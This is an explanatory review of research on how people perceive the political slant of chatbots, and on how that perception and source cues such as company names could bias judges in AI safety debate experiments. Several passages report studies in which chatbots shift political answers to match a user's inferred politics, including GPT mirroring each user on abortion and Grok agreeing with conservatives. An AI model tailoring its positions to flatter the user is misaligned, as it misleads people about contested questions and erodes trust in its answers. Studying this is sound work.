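# Perceived political slant of language models and its effect on user trust and AI debate judging

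## How AI debates are judged, and what it means for a model to seem political

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now a common source of political information. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a survey that estimates one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics. Americans of both parties see most models' answers as leaning left. A model's perceived slant is the political lean that people see in its answers or believe it to have. Most research on perceived slant concerns chat and fact-checking, but it may also matter in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human or machine judge picks the better supported one. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, and it relies on judges responding to the arguments.

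Suppose a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues that the United States should admit more immigrants, and a model from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, argues that it should not. The organisers assign the sides by lot and tell the judges, a Republican and a Democrat, which company built each model. The judges read the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts. We cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether they just disagree about immigration or gave the same arguments different weight because of the company names.

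### The debate procedure

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning.

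"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not know about the passport problem or its solution, but could assess each once an agent had raised it. The agents followed a single line of argument to a point that the judge could settle, without having to list every consideration for and against both places.

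People can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves, such as a backflip in a robot's body, as long as they can recognise a good performance. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, which even an expert would find very hard to evaluate directly. The debate proposal addresses this problem by giving an opponent the job of finding the flaws and a reason to find them. It depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as a question for experiment.

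They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads a question q and whatever the agents say and returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no). With a single agent, the answer is yes if some statement x makes H(q, x) = 1. That covers the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. Now add an opponent who may reply with any statement y. The first agent wins only if

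∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some opening statement survives every possible reply. If the number of turns may grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a similarly limited amount of memory, which researchers think is much larger than NP. The argument is only an analogy for human judges, but it makes one assumption easy to see. H takes in the question and the statements, and nothing else. A judge who also responds to the company names is computing a different function, H(q, x, y, c), with c standing for the names, and the theorem gives no assurance about verdicts that change with c.

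Most experiments have left out c. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. They assigned one copy a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development and the other a false one, and gave each three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose the statement they believed and gave a confidence score before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges without any induced prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance.

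If the same model argues both sides, the company's politics would apply equally to both debaters and could hardly favour either. This is also true of the 2018 proposal, which expects a system to train by playing against itself. Other researchers use blind evaluation, in which judges rate a text without knowing who or what produced it. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams compared human debates with AI-generated ones without being told which was which. The immigration debate differs from both designs because its debaters come from rival companies and its judges know this.

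The sides are assigned, as in most experiments. This departs from the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own answers, and even allowed both to give the same one, so that neither would have to defend a falsehood. When sides are assigned, a judge is wrong to treat a debater's position as evidence of its political lean. The OpenAI model argues for more immigration because it drew that side.

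### Questions without an answer key

Carro and colleagues could report accuracy because each of their debates had a correct side. An experimenter could not specify a correct side beforehand for "Should the United States admit more immigrants?" Parts of the question are factual, such as how immigration affects wages, but two people who agree on all of those parts may still disagree about whether current residents' wages matter more than newcomers' prospects.

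Irving and colleagues, early proponents of debate, conceded that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in a hidden photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where judges may start from moral sentiments that no argument shifts. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds in-group bias to these concerns. It also predicts that some disagreement will survive even "reflective equilibrium", the state in which a person has all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no remaining biases. On its account, a judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone points it out may reach better verdicts through debate than she could alone, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias may reach worse ones, because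 a debater trained to win will supply them.

Researchers can detect bias in a judge even when a debate has no answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They could not compute accuracy, so they counted how often each debater won. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the AI judge favoured whichever spoke second, which is a bias because speaking second does not make a moral position any sounder. The organisers of the immigration debate could run a similar test by giving the transcript to a fresh group of judges with the two company names exchanged. If the verdicts shift, the names influenced them, whichever immigration policy is right.

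### Text, product and developer

A judge who calls a debater "liberal" or "conservative" could be describing the text, the model or the developer. The text includes the wording, the framing, and which points are stressed or left out. The model is a product with a name, a style and a reputation built on earlier answers and on news about them. The developer is the company and the executives who speak, lobby and donate.

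OpenAI shows how far a chatbot's measured slant can be from other signs of its maker's politics. Measured slant is the lean a test assigns without asking ordinary users. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes that place a person on a partisan scale, and noted that chatbots have historically skewed liberal. OpenAI's leaders, however, have donated to Trump's causes. According to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main fundraising group supporting President Trump, and cofounder Sam Altman is also among the AI donors to Trump's causes. The public appears to have noticed some change. In the corporate reputation poll that Axios (2026) publishes with the Harris Poll, OpenAI's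 score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of 1 point in 2026. The poll measures how well people regard a company, not which way they think it leans, and Republicans may have warmed to OpenAI for reasons unrelated to its leaders' donations.

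So the label "OpenAI" can give a single judge reasons both to trust and to distrust a debater. A Republican who remembers ChatGPT's answers may distrust the debater, while another who has read about Brockman's donation may be more receptive. A Democrat could react either way for the opposite reasons. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is another case in which the brand's political associations differ from the slant of the model's answers. A prediction such as "Republicans will discount model X" therefore needs to specify what the Republicans are reacting to.

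They also need to establish that judges recognise the company's name. A Caltech survey found no major partisan gap in awareness of big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, but significant gaps for some AI companies. Men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic. Judges who have never heard of Anthropic will not associate its name above the second debater with any political side.

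### Source cues and discounting

A source cue is information about who is speaking rather than what is said, such as the company names in the immigration debate. Discounting means giving the same statement or argument less weight because of who makes it. Disliking a speaker is not discounting by itself, and neither is rejecting an argument one would reject from anyone. An AI judge can also discount a debater, by rating identical text lower when the debater's label changes.

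In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, the psychologists Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on four current controversies, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publication. The same article appeared under a trusted name for some students and a distrusted one for others. The experimenters wrote the articles so that either source might plausibly have taken either side, which makes the experiment a fair precedent for a debate with assigned sides. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and one on the steel shortage to either a government planning bulletin or a "rightist" newspaper columnist.

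The main analysis covered 61 students and 244 readings. When an article carried a trusted name, opinion moved towards it in a net 23.0% of cases (shifts towards it minus shifts away), compared with 6.6% when the name was distrusted. For the submarine article, the net figure was 36% with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s, though each figure rests on only a few dozen readings. Hovland and Weiss summed up the reaction to the distrusted source as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". The students learned the contents about equally well under both kinds of name, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers on four-item quizzes.

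Their experiment shows a difference between two names, but not how much of the gap is a penalty for *Pravda* and how much is a bonus for Oppenheimer. The psychologists noted that separating the two would take a neutral baseline. Similarly, if an AI debater does worse under one company's name than under another's, researchers can tell whether the first name hurt it or the second helped it only by including a condition with no name.

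In 1953 Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided credibility into expertness and trustworthiness. A Macmillan psychology textbook still defines credibility as how expert and trustworthy an audience perceives a source to be, and says that seeming unbiased makes a source more credible. Perceived slant mainly affects trustworthiness. A judge can think a model is extremely knowledgeable and still suspect it of selecting facts that favor one side.

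Half a century after the Yale experiment, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed the research and found that highly credible sources were generally more persuasive, but that credibility was sometimes a liability. The review sorts the conditions under which this happened by whether they concern the source, message, channel, receiver or "destination", and finds that messages and receivers had been studied most. The average effect of credibility therefore does not reliably predict how a particular judge will respond to a particular argument. One reason, according to Chaiken (1980), is that people sometimes work through the details of a message and sometimes rely on a simple rule, such as trusting experts. A source cue should therefore influence a judge who skims a long transcript more than one who checks every step.

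### Three measures of trust

Studies of trust in AI use the word "trust" for at least three different things. The easiest to measure is the attitude people report to a pollster. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) is an example, but it is about executives, so a respondent could give them the lowest rating and still believe what their companies' chatbots write.

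Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44% of US adults said they use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Claude has about a seventh as many users as ChatGPT, yet its maker, Anthropic, ranked 15th among the 100 most visible companies in the reputation poll that Axios reported in May, far above ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, at 68th. Habit, price and what comes installed on a phone all affect which chatbot people open, so usage is weak evidence of whether they accept its political answers.

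The third measure is belief change, the difference between what a person thinks before and after hearing the model. Hovland and Weiss measured it directly, as did Carro and colleagues in their 2026 experiment. It can differ from reported attitudes even within one group of people. Four weeks after the Yale students read their articles, the trusted names had less effect on their opinions and the distrusted names had more, so that the two effects were almost equal. Yet the students' ratings of the sources had not changed significantly. They still called *Pravda* untrustworthy, but their distrust no longer limited its effect on their opinions. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this "sleeper effect", which *Persuasion and Attitude Change* calls elusive, so it would be rash to expect it with chatbots. Even without this delayed effect, what people say about a source can differ from what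 they take from it, since the students learned as much from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted.

A debate verdict is closest to belief change, but the two can differ. Under the 2018 instructions, judges decide who said the most useful true thing, whereas Carro and colleagues asked their judges which statement they believed. On a factual question, a judge's answers to both will usually match. On immigration, a Democrat can rule that the debater for restriction argued better without changing her own opinion. An experimenter who asked only for her opinion would miss any effect of the company's name on her ruling.

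## Users of both parties judge most models' answers to lean left

A judge can discount a debater for its politics only if she perceives a political slant in what it says. The fullest evidence on how Americans perceive the slant of chatbots' answers comes from Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. In 2025 they asked 10,007 people to assess answers that 24 language models gave on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to lean left.

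Earlier researchers had often given models political quizzes and scored the answers themselves. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Hall thought these quizzes were too unlike ordinary use to show how much slant a user would encounter. He and his colleagues instead asked models questions that people might plausibly ask a chatbot, and had ordinary readers score the answers. They therefore recorded perceived slant directly, rather than the slant measured by a quiz.

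### How paired judgments become a score

Each question presented two opposing policies. One asked whether the United States should enact additional tariffs on foreign goods, and another asked whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Others concerned the death penalty, gun control, school vouchers, transgender rights, birthright citizenship and defunding the police.

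Each respondent saw two models' answers to the same question without learning which models had written them. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says respondents judged which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then said which way the bias ran. The researchers collected 180,126 assessments, an average of 18 per respondent. In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall explains that they compared answers because a contested political question has no correct, unbiased answer to measure against, but researchers can still ask where one answer stands relative to another.

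To see how such judgments turn into a number, suppose each counts as −1 if the reader sees a lean towards the Democrats, +1 if she sees a lean towards the Republicans and 0 if she sees neither. The average is then

slant = (share seeing a Republican lean) − (share seeing a Democratic lean).

Fox Business reports an average score of −0.17 for o3, an OpenAI model from spring 2025. A model would get that score if 30% of readers saw a Democratic lean in its answers, 13% a Republican lean and 57% none, but also if 55% saw a Democratic lean and 38% a Republican one. Likewise, a score near zero could mean that readers found the answers neutral, or that they found half of them slanted one way and half the other.

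Respondents saw a left lean in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. The experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to zero (−0.02), mainly because respondents saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics. They saw a left lean on six and a right lean on three.

With the names hidden, the scores concern the text alone, unless readers recognised a model by its style.

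### Results by company, party and topic

In results the researchers published in May 2025, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Harrison reports that this was true of Republicans and Democrats separately. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from Musk's company xAI had the second strongest. The average leans for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were too close to zero to distinguish from neutral, so some of the leans that Republicans and Democrats saw must have been slight.

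Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, because execution allows no second chance and human life always has value. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and readers judged its answer neutral. They judged an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning, although the average ratings for almost all companies leaned left.

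Hall and his colleagues repeated the ratings with the major models available by late summer 2025, and this time respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning. Respondents placed all five models except Gemini noticeably to the left. Republicans again saw the most left slant, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five.

Grok may have risen to first place without moving left. The second comparison covered fewer models, and companies had released new versions since the first, so OpenAI's models could have moved towards the centre while Grok stayed put. A claim that a particular model is "the most left-leaning" therefore needs a date. Gemini's position was more stable, since it was nearest to neutral in both comparisons. A developer's declared aims may also be a poor guide to its model's text. Musk has promised to make Grok politically neutral, but readers who did not know they were reading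 Grok's answers placed it furthest left.

### A request for neutrality, and what readers prefer

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested whether instructing models to take a neutral stance would reduce perceived slant. The new answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", and the people who rated them perceived less slant. According to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, a statement from the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, the instruction reduced the perceived left lean most among Republicans. Republicans also reported modestly more interest in using the models in future, but stated interest does not show whether they would use the models more or believe them more.

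In the late-summer data, Hall found that Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave unslanted answers the highest quality ratings, by a wide margin. Republicans and Democrats did rate answers that leaned toward their own party more highly than other groups did. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want a chatbot that repeats their own politics back to them.

The quality ratings alone are weak evidence that slant causes readers to rate an answer lower, because a reader who dislikes an answer for some other reason may call it both slanted and poor. The neutrality instruction is a better test because the researchers changed the text themselves, and quality ratings rose when they did. However, a neutral answer usually also includes arguments that a one-sided answer omits, so readers may have rated the answers higher for the extra information. Hall told the Washington Post that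 people like it when a model makes the effort to describe all the arguments.

An answer that readers find neutral can still be wrong. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed that failure. Hall thinks models should lay out the competing positions when a question depends on values and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that it is very hard to decide which questions belong in which group.

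People who want a balanced adviser may not want an advocate to be balanced. In the immigration debate, each model has to argue for the side it drew, so neither could give the kind of answer readers liked best without failing at its task. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents would probably see both transcripts as slanted, in opposite directions.

### Whether the slant is in the reader

Partisans often see bias in balanced coverage, a tendency psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side. A sceptic could argue that chatbots' answers are also balanced, and that conservatives see liberal bias in them because they expect hostility.

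The hostile media effect makes a prediction that the ratings can check. Let t be the slant of the text, with negative numbers for left and positive for right, and let h be the distance by which partisans see a text as leaning away from their own side. Then on average

Republicans see t − h, and Democrats see t + h.

Both parties judged most models to lean left. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did, as the hostile media effect predicts, so the reader contributes something to perceived slant. But the effect cannot explain why Democrats also saw answers leaning toward their own side, since it would lead them to see balanced answers as conservative. The text's own slant, t, must therefore be negative, that is, to the left.

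Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also make this reply and add a second. They chose topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, so they doubt that readers were mistaking plain facts for politics. This second reply fits the death penalty better than tariffs. The statement that tariffs raise prices is an empirical claim, but a reader may hear a political position in it. Hall plans to study questions with clear facts, and he thinks readers might perceive even a just-the-facts tone as bias.

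Readers in both parties might also see a left lean in anonymous answers because they already believe that AI is liberal. Comparing the parties would not reveal this effect, because it would shift both parties' ratings in the same direction. Polls that ask about AI without showing any answers give some idea of how common the belief is.

The belief that AI tools have a liberal bias does not seem widespread. In a poll of voters described in *Voters are using AI to fact check*, about half believed that AI tools are biased, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of all voters, thought the bias was liberal. A 2024 survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats (23% to 14%) to think that AI systems are mostly biased against Democrats. People who used the systems were also more likely than non-users to call them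 mostly fair to every group.

Other polls show that people are wary of AI, but not whether they think it leans left or right. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025) reports that 39% of Americans said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is and 26% were unsure. But the question covered built-in assumptions of any kind, not only political ones. In June 2026, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) found that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. That figure would include any voters who worry only about invented facts.

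These surveys used different questions and samples, so their figures are not directly comparable with the ratings of real answers. Still, a belief held by about a fifth of voters is unlikely to explain why both parties rated nearly every model as left-leaning, so the answers themselves must account for much of the perceived slant. A judge who knows only that a debater is an AI may therefore have no particular expectations about its politics, and form a view once she reads its ordinary answers.

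### Whether the slant is in the test

Other critics accept that the answers lean left but attribute this to how researchers ask for them. The Washington Post's test of June 2026 has become the main example. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the reporter Schaul (2026) adapted questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall and put them to newer models. He read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

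OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It favoured single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and an end to the electoral college. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Gemini was again the exception. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro and reports that it presented both perspectives in 93% of cases.

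But Schaul had given every model a system prompt, a set of instructions that it receives before the user's question. The prompt required answers of no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, without the first person or a title for "the essay". Few people set such limits when they ask a chatbot about abortion or taxes, and 30 words leave little room for a second point of view. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

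A critic of the method re-ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He got similar results when he used the Post's instructions. He then removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt. Finally, he dropped questions on which one position is a fringe view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. He kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

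| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Re-run without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Re-run without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Re-run without system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word "essay" may have mattered too, perhaps because it suggests writing that argues for one side, but the differences in that part of the re-run were within the margin of error.

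The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary ChatGPT user reads, but some lean remains. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, so the critic used a stricter scoring scheme to check for this. After he dropped the fringe questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, though only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments a substantive hearing. For Claude, 29.5% showed some left preference, and every answer gave the other side serious consideration. Most of the remaining lean was moderate. When the critic had the answers graded for their overall position, only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's and none of Claude's were solidly left.

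The objection also applies to the 2025 ratings. Westwood and Hall's team used the same system prompt as the Post, except that it allowed longer answers, so their respondents also read answers written at a ninth-grade level by models whose prompt included the word "essay". Users who type the same questions into an ordinary chat window may find the answers less slanted than those respondents did. It is hard to say how much less, because the critic relied on AI graders and did not ask the public to rate his longer answers.

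The fringe questions distort the 2025 ratings less than they distort the Post's results. The Post's scheme classed opposition to a war of conquest as a left-leaning answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents judged slant for themselves, so a Republican who also opposes conquest could say that she saw none.

### AI graders and human readers

AI models graded the answers in the re-run, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI models to test their own products for political bias. This is far cheaper than surveying thousands of people. Hall objects to companies testing their own products for bias, because a model may miss biases that it shares and because the public has little reason to trust the result. He and his colleagues also found that models were poor at predicting whether a human would see bias in another model's answers. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally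 on request but could not assess bias the way respondents did.

Automated audits that use AI graders may exaggerate how far left chatbots' answers lean. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify news articles by political lean. The models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of "Far Left" articles but only 2.0% of "Far Right" ones. The researchers did not test whether models make the same errors when grading chatbots' answers.

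AI graders also disagree with one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two of them on pairs of prompts that ask for opposing political positions. Claude was more likely than the other grader to mark a pair as uneven when both answers were helpful but one was clearer or better supported. People could also reasonably disagree about whether such pairs are uneven.

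AI graders do well on narrower tasks. Schaul had a small OpenAI model check whether each answer contained a left-leaning or a right-leaning argument, and it agreed with his reading in 98% of cases. Finding an argument in a text is easier than predicting whether a Republican will think the text unfair. Audits that depend on AI graders are therefore most convincing when they count arguments, or when they compare two answers to the same question, because any constant error in the grader then cancels out.

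### Answers that change with the user

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents rated answers that were not tailored to any user. In ordinary use, chatbots often have information about the user from earlier in the conversation or from stored memories of past ones. Several audits from 2026 find that chatbots' political answers change with this information.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that all six models tested leaned left when the prompt gave no information about the asker. They did so both on a 25-item political quiz from the Pew Research Center and in a comparison with Pew's survey respondents on 1,540 questions. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divide the parties most.

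When the researchers then told the models who was asking, the answers moved right for a conservative eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. Models that started further left also moved further right. The researchers take this as a sign that the models adapt to their audience and have no fixed ideology. On this reading, a model given a political quiz with no other information already answers as if a progressive were asking, so telling it that the asker is progressive changes little.

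The eightfold difference fits that account well. The link between starting point and movement is less persuasive, because it rests on six models and a model that starts far to the left has more room to move right whatever the cause. Even if the account is correct, the 2025 ratings still hold for the models' default answers, but a conservative who has told a chatbot about his politics would often read different ones.

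*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in conversations closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 scripted chats with systems from six developers, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took positions that matched each user's politics. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, though it did not tend to agree with them, and it almost never took one with other users. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

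Every system agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they can take sides, and their restraint on abortion reflects how each one handles that topic. Five of the six kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of who was asking. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Two people who discuss abortion with GPT could therefore each think that it shares their politics, and people who formed their opinion of Grok a year apart may have used versions that behave differently.

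Timoneda used scripts as users, but Princeton University researchers ran a field audit of real accounts just before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user asked a set of election questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told which answers had drawn on memory.

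The repetition matters because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. The researchers measured the effect of memory as

(average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer) − (average gap between two answers in the same setting),

so that ordinary variation would not count as personalisation. The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. In one of the larger shifts, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Such recommendations were very rare, with two in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone hardly changed, and the researchers think that the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

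The analysis is preliminary, and an average shift of a tenth of a point would be hard for readers to notice. The shift is far smaller than the mirroring in Timoneda's conversations, probably because his users stated their politics in the same chat and pressed for an opinion, while the Princeton participants asked about candidates and ChatGPT relied on whatever it had stored.

Memory can also change which sources a model relies on. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models fixed search results for questions about the midterms and varied only a short note about the user. When the note said the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media, the models cited sources further to the right. The note about distrust also led to a 6.3 percentage point increase in citations of sources that carry misinformation or conspiracy theories. A reader who judges an answer partly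 by the outlets it cites could see a different slant even if the wording barely changed.

The Republican and Democratic judges in the immigration debate read the same transcript, so personalisation cannot directly explain a difference between their verdicts. It could still affect what each judge expects from a debater labelled as OpenAI's. If both have used ChatGPT for months with its memory on, the Republican may be used to slightly more conservative answers than the Democrat is.

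## The view that perceived slant makes people discount a model

Some researchers expect perceived slant to make a model less convincing, though a reader can notice that a chatbot's answer leans left and still believe it. They think a model changes minds partly because people take it to be neutral, so attacks on its neutrality weaken its influence even if its arguments stay the same. The main evidence comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which reports that ChatGPT changed Americans' beliefs 28% less when they had first read that it was biased against their party.

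### Why seeming neutral might help a model persuade

Researchers usually attribute a chatbot's persuasiveness to what it writes. It supplies a lot of information, tailors it to the person and answers objections. DiGiuseppe and Robison accept this, but suspect that the same text is more persuasive to people who think the writer is neutral. They draw on older research on source credibility, which found that audiences gave less weight to speakers who seemed politically motivated.

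Most experiments on AI persuasion took place before chatbots became a partisan issue. Even in the winter of 2025–26, most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. The researchers expect this to change. Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against woke AI in the federal government. Prominent Democrats have warned that models absorb the group biases in human writing, and left-wing organisers have started a "QuitGPT" movement. If people have believed chatbots partly because they hadn't heard them described as politically slanted, the experiments so far may overstate how persuasive chatbots will be once people have.

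The best evidence that people credit AI with neutrality comes from four experiments with 2,061 people, reported in *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025). Participants received messages that contradicted their own views on potentially polarising issues. They thought an AI source was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than a human source, and they were more receptive to its messages. Tormala explains in a Stanford University article (2025) that when someone from the other side tries to convince us, we assume that we already know what they think and that they are uninformed and biased. A chatbot that people came to see as belonging to the other side might lose this advantage. Lu and colleagues say their evidence that AI sources also help to change attitudes is preliminary, so their firmer result is about willingness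 to listen.

Other researchers found no such advantage when they measured belief change. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief. The conversations worked equally well whether the researchers called the model an AI tool or a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), the AI label made the conversations less effective. People who knew they were talking to an AI lost about 7.9 points more confidence in a health conspiracy theory than a control group did, compared with 13.8 points more for people who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

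These results count against the claim that chatbots persuade because they are AI, but a chatbot might still persuade less if people thought it partisan. The Yale students' reaction to *Pravda* suggests that a speaker with no special advantage can still lose credibility. Testing whether this happens to chatbots requires an experiment in which everyone knows the speaker is an AI and only their beliefs about its politics differ.

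### Four messages before a conversation

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran such an experiment between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with 2,144 Americans from Prolific, a website through which researchers recruit paid participants. They began by looking for beliefs that most academic economists reject. For each of six topics they showed people two opposing statements, asked which they agreed with, and then asked how strongly. The six misconceptions were that:

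- the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must;
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing;
- every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen;
- trade deficits shrink American factories and drive jobs away;
- tax cuts pay for themselves;
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

The researchers chose the topics so that the economists' answers would not all suit one party. Of the people they first recruited, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. The researchers picked one of each person's misconceptions at random and told the person they would discuss it with ChatGPT.

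The model, GPT-4.1, received the question, the person's answer and an instruction to persuade the person of the economists' view. It was told to use whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best, but not to invent evidence. These instructions were the same for everyone, whatever they had read beforehand. The model and the person each wrote three messages.

Each of the four groups read a different text beforehand. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), contains the full wording. The control group saw only a request to click when a button appeared. A second group read an undirected warning, which mentioned bias without specifying its direction. According to this warning, ChatGPT's training data were diverse, no system could be perfectly neutral, and companies were working to reduce bias. It advised people to treat the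 answers as helpful tools and not as the last word on contested issues.

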